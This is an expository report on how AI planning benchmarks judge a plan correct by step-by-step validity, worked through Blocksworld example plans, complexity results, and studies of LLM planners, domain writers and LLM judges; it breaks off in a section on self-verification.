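# Step-by-step validity as the test of a correct plan in AI planning benchmarks

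## What a plan is and when it is valid

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates from the 1960s, studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Such a sequence is a plan, and a program that searches for one is a planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of getting a package from Paris to London by loading it onto a truck, driving to London and unloading it. Researchers call a plan valid, and count it as correct, only if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In recent years they have applied the same test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Findings about whether these models can plan depend heavily on how strictly researchers apply the test.

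### The classical planning problem

Classical planning is the simplest version of the problem. The planner knows the starting situation completely, each action has exactly one outcome and takes no time, and the goal concerns only the situation at the end. Other branches of planning drop one or another of these assumptions, for instance by letting actions have random outcomes or last for a while. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a classical planning problem by six components:

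- a finite set of states *S*
- an initial state *s*₀
- a set of goal states *S*_G, which is part of *S*
- a set of actions *A*, of which only some are applicable in any one state
- a transition function *f*, which assigns to a state *s* and an action *a* applicable in it exactly one next state, *f*(*a*, *s*)
- a cost for each action, which may be zero but not negative

A solution is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from *s*₀ to one of the goal states. Because *f* is a function, the initial state and the list of actions determine every later state, so anyone who works through the plan correctly will get the same result.

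Most problems of interest have too many states to list. Thirty facts that can each be true or false give about a billion combinations. Planners therefore describe a state by the set of facts that are true in it, and an action by its preconditions and effects. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the action can take place, and an effect is a fact that the action makes true or false.

Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, express this with sets. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set add(*a*) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. The action is applicable in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, in other words if all its preconditions are among the facts true in *s*. Applying it produces the state

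*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Applying an action removes the facts it deletes, adds the facts it adds, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. A plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ therefore passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. It is valid if pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every step *i* and *g* ⊆ *s*ₙ, where pre(*a*ᵢ) is the set of facts that *a*ᵢ requires and *g* is the set of goal facts. The final state may contain facts besides those in *g*, so valid plans for the same goal can end in different states.

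Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote the same definition in Isabelle/HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs. In their version, an empty plan leaves the state unchanged. In a longer plan, the first action's precondition must hold in the current state, and the remaining actions must pass the same test from the state that action produces. They also make explicit the convention that any fact missing from the description of a state counts as false.

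The standard notation for all this is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Planning researchers introduced it in 1998 together with the International Planning Competition, because existing planners each supported their own language and this made them hard to compare. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain contains the kinds of facts and the actions, and the problem contains the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, so that one domain can serve for any number of problems. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, a benchmark for language models, illustrate the notation with an action from a domain about moving blocks. With the variable renamed and the effects in a different order, it looks like this:

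```
(:action put-down
 :parameters (?block)
 :precondition (holding ?block)
 :effect (and (on-table ?block) (clear ?block) (arm-empty)
              (not (holding ?block))))
```

The variable `?block` stands for any block, so the action is a template that becomes a concrete action when a particular block replaces the variable. Its one precondition is that the hand is holding the block. Afterwards the block is on the table and "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. The last effect, marked `not`, removes the fact that the hand is holding the block. Without this effect, the hand would be both empty and holding the block in the resulting state.

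### A Blocksworld problem and four plans

The domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table and can hold one block at a time. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for writing PDDL from plain descriptions, includes the full definitions of all four Blocksworld actions. The other three are picking up, unstacking and stacking. The hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table and clear and the hand is empty. Unstacking a block from another has the same conditions, except that the block must be on the other block instead of on the table. The hand can stack a block on another if it is holding the first and the second is clear, and the second is no longer clear afterwards.

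One problem from *PlanBench* is small enough to follow by hand. The red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, the blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The only goal is for the orange block to be on the red block. This report uses four plans for this problem as examples throughout.

- **Plan A:** unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up orange, stack orange on red.
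- **Plan B:** unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, pick up orange, stack orange on red.
- **Plan C:** unstack yellow from orange, pick up orange, stack orange on red.
- **Plan D:** unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, pick up orange, put down orange.

Plan A is the answer GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the problem. Plan B is their reference plan, which a planner produced. Plan C is plan B with the second step missing, and plan D is plan B with the wrong last step.

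The table traces plans B and C state by state.

| Step | Plan B | State afterwards | Plan C | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Red on blue, yellow on orange; blue and orange on the table; red and yellow clear; hand empty | | Same as for plan B |
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Hand holding yellow; red on blue; blue and orange on the table; red and orange clear | Unstack yellow from orange | Same as for plan B |
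| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand empty; red on blue; blue, orange and yellow on the table; red, orange and yellow clear | Pick up orange | None: the hand is not empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Hand holding orange; red on blue; blue and yellow on the table; red and yellow clear | Stack orange on red | None |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Orange on red, red on blue; blue and yellow on the table; orange and yellow clear; hand empty | | |

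Tracking the state is simple, but every fact has to be right. In an extended version of their benchmark paper (first posted in 2022), Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues gave GPT-4 this same starting position and asked for the state after the first step. The model got six facts right but also said the blue block was clear, when the red block was still on top of it.

Picking up orange requires that orange be on the table, that it be clear, and that the hand be empty. At step 2 of plan C, the first two preconditions hold, but the third does not because the hand is still holding yellow. The transition function is undefined for an inapplicable action, so plan C has no state after step 2 and therefore no final state in which to check for the goal. If the effects were applied anyway, the hand would hold two blocks at once. After the last step, orange would be on red, and the hand would be both empty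 and holding yellow. The state description would include the goal fact, but no real arrangement of the blocks would match that description.

Plan D has the opposite fault. Each action is applicable when its turn comes, so the plan is executable and has a well-defined final state. However, its last two steps cancel out, which puts orange back on the table and leaves the same state that plan B reaches after step 2. The goal does not hold in that state, so plan D is not valid.

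Plans A and B are both valid but end differently. Plan B leaves a tower of three blocks, with orange on red and red on blue. Plan A leaves orange on red, with red on the table and blue by itself. The goal has no condition on what is under red, so both endings satisfy it, and Valmeekam and colleagues marked plan A as a success even though it differs from their reference plan.

A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. When Valmeekam and colleagues assigned each action a cost of one minute and asked for the quickest plan, GPT-4 gave plan A again and correctly added up its total of six minutes. Plan B takes only four. Moving red to the table was unnecessary because red was already clear and orange could go on top of it.

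Optimality and validity are thus separate requirements, and researchers choose which to test. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning accepts only a valid plan with the lowest total action cost. Corrêa and colleagues tested language models on satisficing planning because the models are not guaranteed to find an optimal plan. Under that standard, plans A and B receive the same credit.

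### How hard it is to check a plan

Checking whether a plan is valid takes polynomial time, which means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A validator, a program that decides whether a given plan is valid, essentially follows the definition of validity. It checks each action's preconditions against the current state, updates the state, and moves on to the next action, then checks the goal against the final state. Lin and colleagues note that this still takes polynomial time when the actions come as templates with variables, since matching a concrete action to its template is easy. However, the input includes the plan itself, and Bylander (1994) points out in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that the length of a solution may be exponential in the size of the problem.

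Proving that no lower-cost plan exists, by contrast, requires ruling out every other possible plan that might cost less. This task is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists generally assume that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

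Bylander proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a planning problem has any solution, and also whether it has one of at most *k* steps. To show that limited memory is enough, he checks whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another by trying every possible halfway state and checking each half the same way. This can take a very long time, but the computer needs to remember only about log *N* states at once.

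The result extends to checking whether a particular plan is optimal. Any planning problem can be modified by setting the cost of all its actions to zero and adding one new action that costs 1, has no preconditions and achieves the goal immediately. The plan consisting of only the new action is valid. It is optimal exactly when the original problem has no solution, because any lower-cost plan would have to cost zero and so could use only the original actions. A fast general method for confirming optimality would therefore also provide a fast way to decide whether a problem has a solution.

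However, Lin and colleagues show that confirming optimality is coNP-complete when cost is the number of actions and the plan is part of the input. That is still hard, though probably easier than PSPACE-complete. If a better plan exists, it is shorter than the one given, so anyone who finds it can quickly show that the claim of optimality is false. There is no comparable shortcut for confirming that the claim is true.

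Individual domains can also be easier than the general case. Katz and colleagues note that in Blocksworld, finding some valid plan takes only polynomial time, while finding a shortest one is NP-complete. The easy method is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, as plan A does. Katz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about planning in general from a domain with such a method, since anyone who knows it can solve every problem there without search. That caution seems fair for Blocksworld results, including good ones.

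For a problem this small, it is still feasible to prove that a plan is optimal. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, observe that a plan is its own certificate of correctness, but its optimality needs a separate certificate. Their certificate is based on an invariant, a statement about states and the cost of reaching them. The proof must show that the statement is true at the start, that no action can make it false, and that it rules out reaching the goal for less than the claimed cost.

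For the *PlanBench* problem, where each action has a cost of 1, the following invariant is enough to prove that plan B is optimal. Orange is clear only after at least one action, clear with the hand empty only after at least two, in the hand only after at least three, and on top of another block only after at least four. At the start orange is under yellow, so none of these conditions holds. Each condition after the first depends on an earlier one. The hand can pick up orange only if orange is clear and the hand is empty, and it can stack orange only if it is already holding it. Reaching the goal therefore takes at least four actions, and plan B takes exactly four.

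## Why one impossible step makes a whole plan incorrect

Plan C (unstack yellow from orange, pick up orange, stack orange on red) is one step short of a valid plan. All three of its actions appear in plan B, in the same order. Under the definition of validity it nevertheless fails just as a random list of actions would. The case for so strict a verdict is an argument with four premises:

1. The formal model fixes the task. The initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions settle what counts as a solution.
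2. An inapplicable action has no defined result.
3. The test of each later step, and finally of the goal, takes place in the state that the plan has reached so far.
4. A correct answer is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

Suppose that step *k* of an *n*-step plan is inapplicable in state *s*ₖ₋₁. By premise 2, there is no state *s*ₖ. Without *s*ₖ, we cannot test the preconditions of step *k* + 1 or apply its effects, so by premise 3 there is no *s*ₖ₊₁ either, and so on up to *s*ₙ. The condition *g* ⊆ *s*ₙ therefore cannot hold, so the plan does not lead to the goal and is incorrect by premise 4. Premise 1 rules out appeals to what real blocks would do or to what the plan was evidently meant to say.

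Premise 3 also rules out the more lenient method of testing each action in the state where the reference plan takes it. Stacking orange on red is applicable in the state that plan B reaches after three steps. Plan C ends with the same action but never reaches that state, so the action's applicability there does not make plan C correct.

An impossible step makes a plan incorrect wherever it comes. If plan B had a fifth action, putting down yellow when the hand is already empty, the first four steps would still reach the goal, but the five-step plan would be invalid. This is probably the hardest case to accept, because the answer contains a complete valid plan. The reason for rejecting it is that the answer is the whole sequence, and anyone who carries it out will reach the impossible step. A benchmark could use a different rule and accept every plan that begins with a valid one.

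Under these premises, a valid plan can contain useless steps. Inserting "pick up yellow, put down yellow" after the second step of plan B would leave it valid. A valid plan also doesn't have to be optimal or match the reference plan, so plan A passes. The verdict "incorrect" doesn't indicate how much of a plan needs to change. Adding one step repairs plan C, while another invalid plan might need a complete rewrite.

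### Other ways to treat an impossible step

By convention, an inapplicable action has no resulting state, but planning researchers have sometimes chosen a different rule. The obvious alternative is to skip the action and leave the state unchanged. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020), a paper on planning with missing domain knowledge, uses this rule under the name "Generous Execution".

Plan C still fails if the grader skips impossible actions. The hand is holding yellow, so it can't pick up orange, and it can't stack orange on red without holding orange. The plan ends with yellow in the hand and orange on the table, so it misses the goal. Skipping does change the verdict on other plans. If "pick up orange" comes before the four steps of plan B, it is impossible because yellow is on top of orange, but a grader who skips it will see the remaining steps reach the goal.

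Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) had a good reason to adopt the skipping rule in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*. They studied domains whose author is unsure about some preconditions and effects. For example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that leaves it unable to lift heavy balls. With *K* such uncertainties, there are 2ᴷ possible complete domains, and they define a plan's robustness as the total probability of the domains in which it reaches the goal. A careful planner would add backup actions in case an earlier action turns out to be impossible. Under the standard rule, these backups are useless because the impossible action has already made the whole plan fail.

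The rule for failed actions can change a plan's robustness. In one example, a plan has two actions and three uncertainties, which make eight possible domains. The first action achieves the goal but may need a fact that is false at the start. The second is possible in any case and may also achieve the goal. If a failed action leaves the state unchanged, the plan succeeds in six of the eight domains. If a failed action ends the plan, it succeeds in only four. When all eight domains are equally likely, the robustness is 3/4 under the first rule and 1/2 under the second.

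So the skipping rule is coherent, and it is better when nobody can know in advance whether a step is possible. The *PlanBench* problem has no such uncertainty, because Valmeekam and colleagues state in the prompt, in plain English, that a block can be picked up only with an empty hand. A language model that answers with plan C has broken a rule it was given.

The other option is to ignore preconditions and apply the effects anyway. Plan C then appears to reach the goal, but in the contradictory state described earlier. Checking the final state for contradictions does not catch every such plan. If "put down yellow" comes at the end of plan C, the contradiction disappears and the final state is exactly the one that plan B reaches, even though a hand that can hold only one block lifted orange while holding yellow. Ignoring preconditions also makes the problem trivial, because the single action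 "stack orange on red" adds the goal fact from any starting state.

A sounder way to give a failed step a result is to describe that result in the domain. Fox and Long (2003) discuss an action that heats a pan of water in *PDDL2.1*, an extension of PDDL to durations and numbers. Their simple version doesn't describe what happens beyond the boiling point. If a plan also applies a blowtorch to the pan and the temperature would go past 100 degrees, the plan is invalid. They add that a fuller model could include the consequences, so that a planner could exploit or avoid them.

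The same is possible in Blocksworld. The domain's writer could replace picking up with "try to pick up", an action that has no preconditions and whose effects occur only if the usual conditions for picking up hold. PDDL allows such conditional effects. If the other actions had the same form, plan C would be executable but would still miss the goal. Premise 2 therefore lets the domain's writer, rather than the grader, decide whether to model failed attempts, and the decision comes before there is a plan to judge. That seems a better reason for the premise than any claim about how physical blocks behave.

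### Agents that notice a failed step and recover

A robot that starts to carry out plan C might try to pick up orange and fail because its hand is full. It could then detect the failure, put yellow on the table, pick up orange and stack it on red. It would be odd to say that this robot had failed, which seems to count against premise 4.

However, this success came from everything the robot did during the episode, including a step missing from plan C. Without the failed attempt, the log of the robot's actions matches plan B exactly. The end-state test and the step-by-step test therefore give the same result for the actions that took effect, and differ only on the list written in advance. When a benchmark supplies a starting position and asks for a plan, it has only that list to judge.

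Planning research uses a different kind of solution for agents that respond to what happens. In non-deterministic planning, where an action can have several outcomes, Katz and colleagues note that a solution is typically a policy, which assigns an action to each state. Checking a policy takes polynomial time in the size of the policy. *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam and colleagues, has eight tests, including one for replanning after an unexpected change that is separate from the test for producing a plan.

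Recovery also depends on the environment. In Blocksworld every action can be undone, so a mistake only adds some extra steps. Fox and Long give an example where recovery is not always possible. An agent in a dark basement wants to pick up a coin, which it can do only in the light, and it has a single match that burns for less than five units of time. If it reaches for the coin before striking the match, it can still recover, but if it tries the same impossible step after the match has burned out, it cannot. Nguyen and colleagues point out that repeated attempts help when the outcome is random, but a gripper with the suspected fault will fail on a heavy ball every time.

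Judging an episode by its end state makes sense for an agent that will receive feedback in use. But the end state also depends on perception, recovery and how well the environment tolerates mistakes, so success is weak evidence that the agent could have written a valid plan beforehand. When a failed attempt would be expensive or irreversible, that plan matters most.

### Tasks without a precise model

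A more basic difficulty for Premise 1 is that many of the tasks people give to language models have no formal model. Katz and colleagues, who argue that research on planning with language models should keep the rigour of older planning research, raise this objection to their own position under the heading "LLM Planning Is a Different Problem". In open-ended tasks, the possible states and actions are not fully specified, the goal may shift, the agent may see only part of the situation, and nobody has written down what each action does. A strict validity test could then mismeasure progress or penalise systems that are useful in practice. Katz and colleagues grant that the objection is strongest when a task's states, actions and goals have no precise meaning, so that correctness is a matter of degree and nobody can audit it.

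They reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone formalises them. Researchers should identify a well-defined version of the task, where correctness can be checked, and compare systems on that version.

The reply holds for most of the items on the list. A planning problem can be stated precisely even when the agent sees only part of the situation or does not know exactly what its actions do. Conformant planning covers uncertain initial states, and probabilistic planning covers uncertain outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues handle domains with unknown preconditions, and their robustness measure shows that correctness can be exactly defined even when it comes in degrees. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to stop checking whether steps are possible.

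The reply is weaker for vague tasks. Suppose someone wants a relaxing weekend for their parents. A well-defined version might include a budget, opening hours and train times, and a validator could then reject a plan with an impossible connection. That check is useful because an impossible connection ruins the weekend however vague the rest of the request is. But the formal version probably leaves out "relaxing", so a plan could score perfectly and still produce a dreary weekend. Katz and colleagues show how to get a measurement that others can check, but not that it measures what the person wanted, and for some tasks it will cover only part of that.

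### Whether usefulness is enough

Katz and colleagues call a second objection "Utility Beats Guarantees; Success Is What Matters". People who raise it accept that the task is well defined but question the demand for guarantees. Practical planning systems often rely on rules of thumb, and an independent validator or feedback during execution catches their mistakes. On this view, planning methods should be judged by how often the whole system succeeds and how good its plans are, given equal computing budgets and honest reporting of failures, and requiring the same formal guarantee from every method would be too rigid.

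They accept that a system can keep sampling until a validator approves a plan, if the generator has a reasonable chance of producing a valid one. It has that chance when valid plans are common among the candidates, or when the problem resembles ones the generator has already seen. But they argue that valid plans are often extremely rare, because the number of candidates grows so quickly with the length of the plan. As a rough illustration, if each step had an independent 95% chance of being right, a 10-step plan would be valid about 60% of the time, but a 200-step plan only about once in 28,500 attempts.

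This answer is a sound warning against treating repeated sampling as a general remedy, but it does not refute the objection. That depends on how often a particular generator produces valid plans, which only an experiment can establish. Errors in successive steps need not be independent, and a good generator might make very few of them. Katz and colleagues ask for the evidence that would settle this: acceptance rates, budgets and results on newly generated problems.

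The objection leaves the step-by-step standard in place, because a system that samples until a validator accepts its plan uses that standard to decide when to stop. The dispute is over whether the generator itself must be sound, and Katz and colleagues agree that adding a sound validator can make the whole system sound.

Some branches of planning build usefulness into the definition of a solution. In oversubscription planning, for instance, there may be too few resources to achieve every goal, so the aim is to achieve the most valuable combination. A plan that misses some goals can then be a good answer. These branches relax what the final state must contain, but every step must still be possible.

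### Valid plans for the wrong problem

The argument so far assumes that the formal model describes the task correctly. That assumption is safe in *PlanBench*, because a program generates each problem in PDDL and then translates it into English. Many researchers now do the reverse. They have a language model translate an English description into PDDL, then use an ordinary planner to find the plan. A sound planner returns only plans that are valid for the problem it receives, so a validator that uses the same PDDL will not reveal mistakes in it.

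Suppose a language model writes the Blocksworld domain but leaves out the precondition that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block. Plan C is then valid. It is also the shortest valid plan, so an optimal planner would return it instead of plan B. Only a check against the correct domain would reveal the impossible step.

In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models write planning domains. To rule out memorised answers, they wrote 24 new domains by hand, eight at each of three levels of difficulty. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an English summary of each domain and its types of objects and facts, and had to write the actions in PDDL. The sparsest version supplied only each action's name and parameters, while fuller versions also described what the action does. A syntax checker returned error messages for up to three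 rounds of correction.

For each of the 16 easy and medium domains, a planner produced the 100 best plans for each of two problems, once with the generated domain and once with the true one. VAL, a widely used validator, then tested every plan in the other domain. The two domains counted as equivalent only if every plan passed. GPT-5-mini did best on this test. Between 96% and 100% of its domains passed the syntax check, which the paper's table of structural scores labels "executability". But only 4 of the 16 domains were equivalent to the true ones when it wrote the actions one at a time and could revise earlier ones, and 5 of 16 when it wrote them all at once.

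For each of the eight hard domains, Tantakoun and colleagues used four problems and exchanged one plan in each direction between the true domain and the generated one. GPT-OSS-120B did best, with both plans passing in 34.4% of cases. Across the nine models, the most common fault was a generated domain that permitted too much. Plans from the true domain worked in the generated one, but plans from the generated domain failed in the true one, often because the generated actions lacked preconditions. A missing precondition is more harmful than a superfluous one because it produces plans like plan C. A superfluous precondition can make a planner miss a plan or find a longer one, but the plans it does find also work in the true domain.

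Language models also had trouble finding such omissions in actions written by others. Tantakoun and colleagues added a fact to an action or removed one, then asked the nine models to identify it. On average, the models were right 54.9% of the time for additions and 44.5% for removals. Including two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on removals to 54.2% and left accuracy on additions almost unchanged at 54.8%.

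The equivalence results probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because a single failure among as many as 400 plans disqualifies a domain. In the sparsest version of the task, a precondition may also be impossible to infer from an action's name, so a domain without it could be a reasonable reading. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier. The results still show that a domain can pass a syntax check and yield plans, yet differ from the intended domain in ways that make those plans fail.

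The other half of a PDDL description, the problem file, can be wrong in the same way. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planetarium* that a validator alone gives false positives, because a language model can write a solvable problem that has nothing to do with the request. Comparing the file word for word with a reference file gives false negatives, because the same problem can be written in many ways. They therefore define two problems in the same domain as equivalent when a one-to-one renaming turns the initial state and set of goal states of one into those of the other.

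The definition compares sets of goal states because different lists of goal facts can describe the same set. Suppose the goal in the four-block problem were a single tower, with orange on red, red on blue and blue on yellow. In every state that satisfies these three facts, yellow is on the table, orange is clear and the hand is empty. A file that lists all six facts has the same goal as a file that lists only the first three.

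The algorithm first adds to each goal all the facts that hold in every goal state reachable from the initial state. It then represents each problem as a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and lines that link each fact to its objects and record their order. Next, it looks for a one-to-one matching between the two graphs that preserves all the links and labels. If the request doesn't specify which blocks to use, as in "make a tower of height 3", it matches the initial states and the goals separately. Zuo and colleagues proved that the algorithm is correct under their definition. However, finding the implied goal facts efficiently requires special code for each domain, and they wrote it for only three: Blocksworld; Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms; and a simplified version of Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles.

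Because the definition allows any renaming, it can treat two problems as equivalent even when the names matter. In the *PlanBench* problem, red is on blue and yellow is on orange. Swapping red with yellow and blue with orange leaves this starting position unchanged, but turns the goal "orange on red" into "blue on yellow". The definition counts the two problems as equivalent, but a plan for the second would build the wrong stack for someone who asked for orange on red.

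In the original experiments, a PDDL parser could read 96.1% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% were solvable, and 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Counting every solvable file as correct would have overstated the number of correct files nearly fourfold. Part of the gap arose because the models often declared types for the objects even though the Blocksworld and Gripper domains in the prompt had none. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

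Newer models have almost closed the gap on these three domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran about 60 *Planetarium* problems per condition and allowed up to two rounds of repair. The final files were equivalent to the reference in 93% to 98% of cases for GPT-5.5 and in all cases for Claude Opus 4.7. Repair contributed little because both models' first drafts were already equivalent in 93% to 98% of cases.

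The results are less clear for problems with durations and numerical quantities, which have no such equivalence test. Rosa and colleagues could check only whether a file matched the reference exactly, apart from the names of objects and the order of facts. Between 7% and 25% of the two models' files matched, although 93% to 100% had passed every check that works without a reference. Exact matching is too strict to measure the error rate. On the *Planetarium* problems without a worked example, all of Opus 4.7's files were equivalent to the reference, but only 77% matched it exactly.

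One of the checks that need no reference used a language model to compare each file with the English description. Rosa and colleagues audited by hand 24 verdicts from experiments that used the older GPT-4.1-mini for this check, and agreed with 13. The model had accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

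## Plans that sound right and plans that are shown to be right

A plan is plausible to the extent that it matches what its reader expects. Plan C (unstack yellow from orange, pick up orange, stack orange on red) is very plausible because most people would describe the job in much the same way. People normally put down one block before picking up the next, so a reader can unknowingly supply the missing step, putting yellow down, and end up judging plan B instead.

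Plan A, by contrast, is valid, but a reader who expects every step to serve a purpose may suspect a mistake because the plan moves red to the table for no apparent reason.

A plan that sounds right is somewhat more likely to be valid, because people's expectations about blocks and trucks are mostly right. Sounding right is probably weaker evidence when a language model wrote the plan. These models learn from text by people, who often leave out steps that everyone takes for granted, so a model can produce a familiar-sounding plan with the same gaps. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), plans that models write directly often contain actions that look reasonable but violate preconditions.

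A validator avoids the problem by computing the state after each step. Researchers who don't use one usually ask people to judge the plan, compare it with a reference plan, or ask a language model, which may be the same one that wrote it.

### Human raters

An early experiment shows how far human judgement and executability can diverge. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models to break household tasks such as "make breakfast" into steps for VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 kinds of action. The tasks had no formal goals, so Huang and colleagues measured human judgement and executability separately. Ten people answered yes or no to whether the steps could complete each task. A plan was executable if the simulator recognised every action and object and every precondition was met. For example, an agent must open a fridge before taking milk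 from it. The test covered 88 tasks, and the simulator tried the plans in seven homes.

| Source of the plans | Judged correct by raters | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 77.86% | 7.79% |
| GPT-3, with steps translated into allowed actions | 66.13% | 73.05% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 29.25% | 39.40% |
| People | 70.05% | 100% |

Raters approved of GPT-3's plans more often than plans written by people, yet the simulator could run only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans. Part of this gap comes from the simulator's limited vocabulary. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is possible in a real kitchen, but the simulator has no matching action and object. The failures therefore include both impossible steps and steps that had no equivalent in the simulator. The comparison is also a little unfair to people, who had to write their plans in a graphical interface with a fixed set of actions.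 VirtualHome lacked actions that some tasks needed, so the raters may have been right to call people's plans for those tasks incomplete.

To make GPT-3's plans executable, Huang and colleagues used a second language model to replace each step with the most similar of 47,522 allowed steps. GPT-3 then continued from the replacement. The researchers also put the most similar solved task in the prompt as an example. Executability rose to 73%, but the share of plans that raters judged correct fell by almost 12 percentage points. Some of that loss was real, because the second model handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly and some plans stopped too early.

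The raters' typical error was to overlook missing steps, as a reader of plan C might. Smaller models sometimes answered "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed". Huang and colleagues found that such answers could mislead raters, who also overlooked the missing common-sense actions.

GPT-2's results show why executability is not enough either. Most of its executable plans repeated the example from the prompt, which was for a different task. Like plan D, they could be carried out but didn't achieve the requested task. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to report the two measures separately.

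### Likeness to a reference plan

Comparing a plan with a reference plan requires no raters or simulator. The strictest version accepts only an exact match. If the reference plan is valid, exact matching never accepts an invalid plan, but it rejects every valid alternative. In the *PlanBench* problem, the reference is plan B, so exact matching would reject plan A, which is also valid. The more ways there are to reach a goal, the more this method understates a model's success rate.

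A softer comparison gives credit for overlap, but it can score invalid plans too high and valid plans too low. Huang and colleagues took the longest series of steps that two plans share in the same order and divided its length by the length of the longer plan. By this measure, plan C, which is impossible, scores 3/4 against plan B, while plan A, which is valid, scores only 2/3 because it has two extra steps.

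The VirtualHome results also suggest that likeness to human-written plans is a poor guide to correctness. Even two people's plans for the same task never scored above 0.489 out of 1 for likeness. A smaller GPT-3 that Huang and colleagues had trained on human-written plans produced plans much closer to the human ones than the largest GPT-3 did (34% against 18% on average), but raters judged fewer of its plans correct (65% against 78%). Huang and colleagues used likeness only as a substitute where human ratings would have been impractical, and it seems unsuitable for more than that.

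### Other language models as judges

A language model can read a plan in any wording and give a verdict in seconds, which makes it an attractive judge for tasks without a validator. Katz and colleagues accept model judges for some question-answering tasks but call them unreliable for planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that model judges tend to be lenient and that the framing of a question can change their verdicts. Leniency is a particular problem for plans like C, which have a single fault in otherwise sensible text.

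Researchers can measure how well a model checks plans because a validator supplies the right answers. In the verification task in *PlanBench*, Valmeekam and colleagues show the model three worked examples: a valid plan, an executable plan that misses the goal, and a plan with an impossible step. The model then has to judge a new plan and explain any fault. For plan C, it would have to call the plan invalid, name "pick up orange" as the first inapplicable action, and say that the hand is not empty. For plan D, it would have to name the missing goal fact.

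In 2023, GPT-4 answered 352 of 600 such questions correctly, or 58.7%. InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answered 72 correctly. GPT-4 was better at checking plans than at writing them, since it produced valid plans for only 206 of the 600 problems in the planning task. But it still failed about two in five of the checking questions, which makes it a poor replacement for a validator. A correct "no" with the wrong explanation counts as a failure, so the score can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

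*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) sets a narrower task across 13 domains. The model receives a sequence of actions and must give the position of the first action that cannot be applied. OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with 78%, followed by GPT-4o with 62% and DeepSeek R1 with 53%. o1-preview scored only 26%, though it led on most of the benchmark's other tasks.

That last result is probably misleading. When o1-preview was wrong, its answer was off by one position 86% of the time. If these near misses counted as correct, its score would be about 90%. Counting from zero instead of one can't explain all of these errors, because they went in both directions. An off-by-one answer may do no harm if the user only wants to know whether a plan fails, but it points anyone trying to repair the plan to the wrong step. The task also can't show how often a model rejects valid plans, because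 the model only has to say where a sequence fails.

The newest model in either test dates from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) addresses a more lasting question, whether a model that learns to check short plans can also check much longer ones. It studies this mathematically for transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It analyzes whether plan checking can be expressed in a restricted formal language, which represents the procedures that transformers can learn on short inputs and apply to longer ones. Many classical domains have a structural property called well-formedness that can make plan checking expressible in this language. Without such restrictions, or with conditional effects, plan checking can't be expressed in it. These results concern what training can achieve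 in principle and don't give the error rate of any particular model.

### Models that check their own plans

A model that can check plans better than it can write them might improve by criticising its own work. In complexity theory, checking is the easier task, since it takes polynomial time while finding a plan is PSPACE-complete in general. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that this difference carries over to language models. The theory compares the best procedures for each task, so it may not apply to a language model that answers mainly by retrieving something similar from its training.

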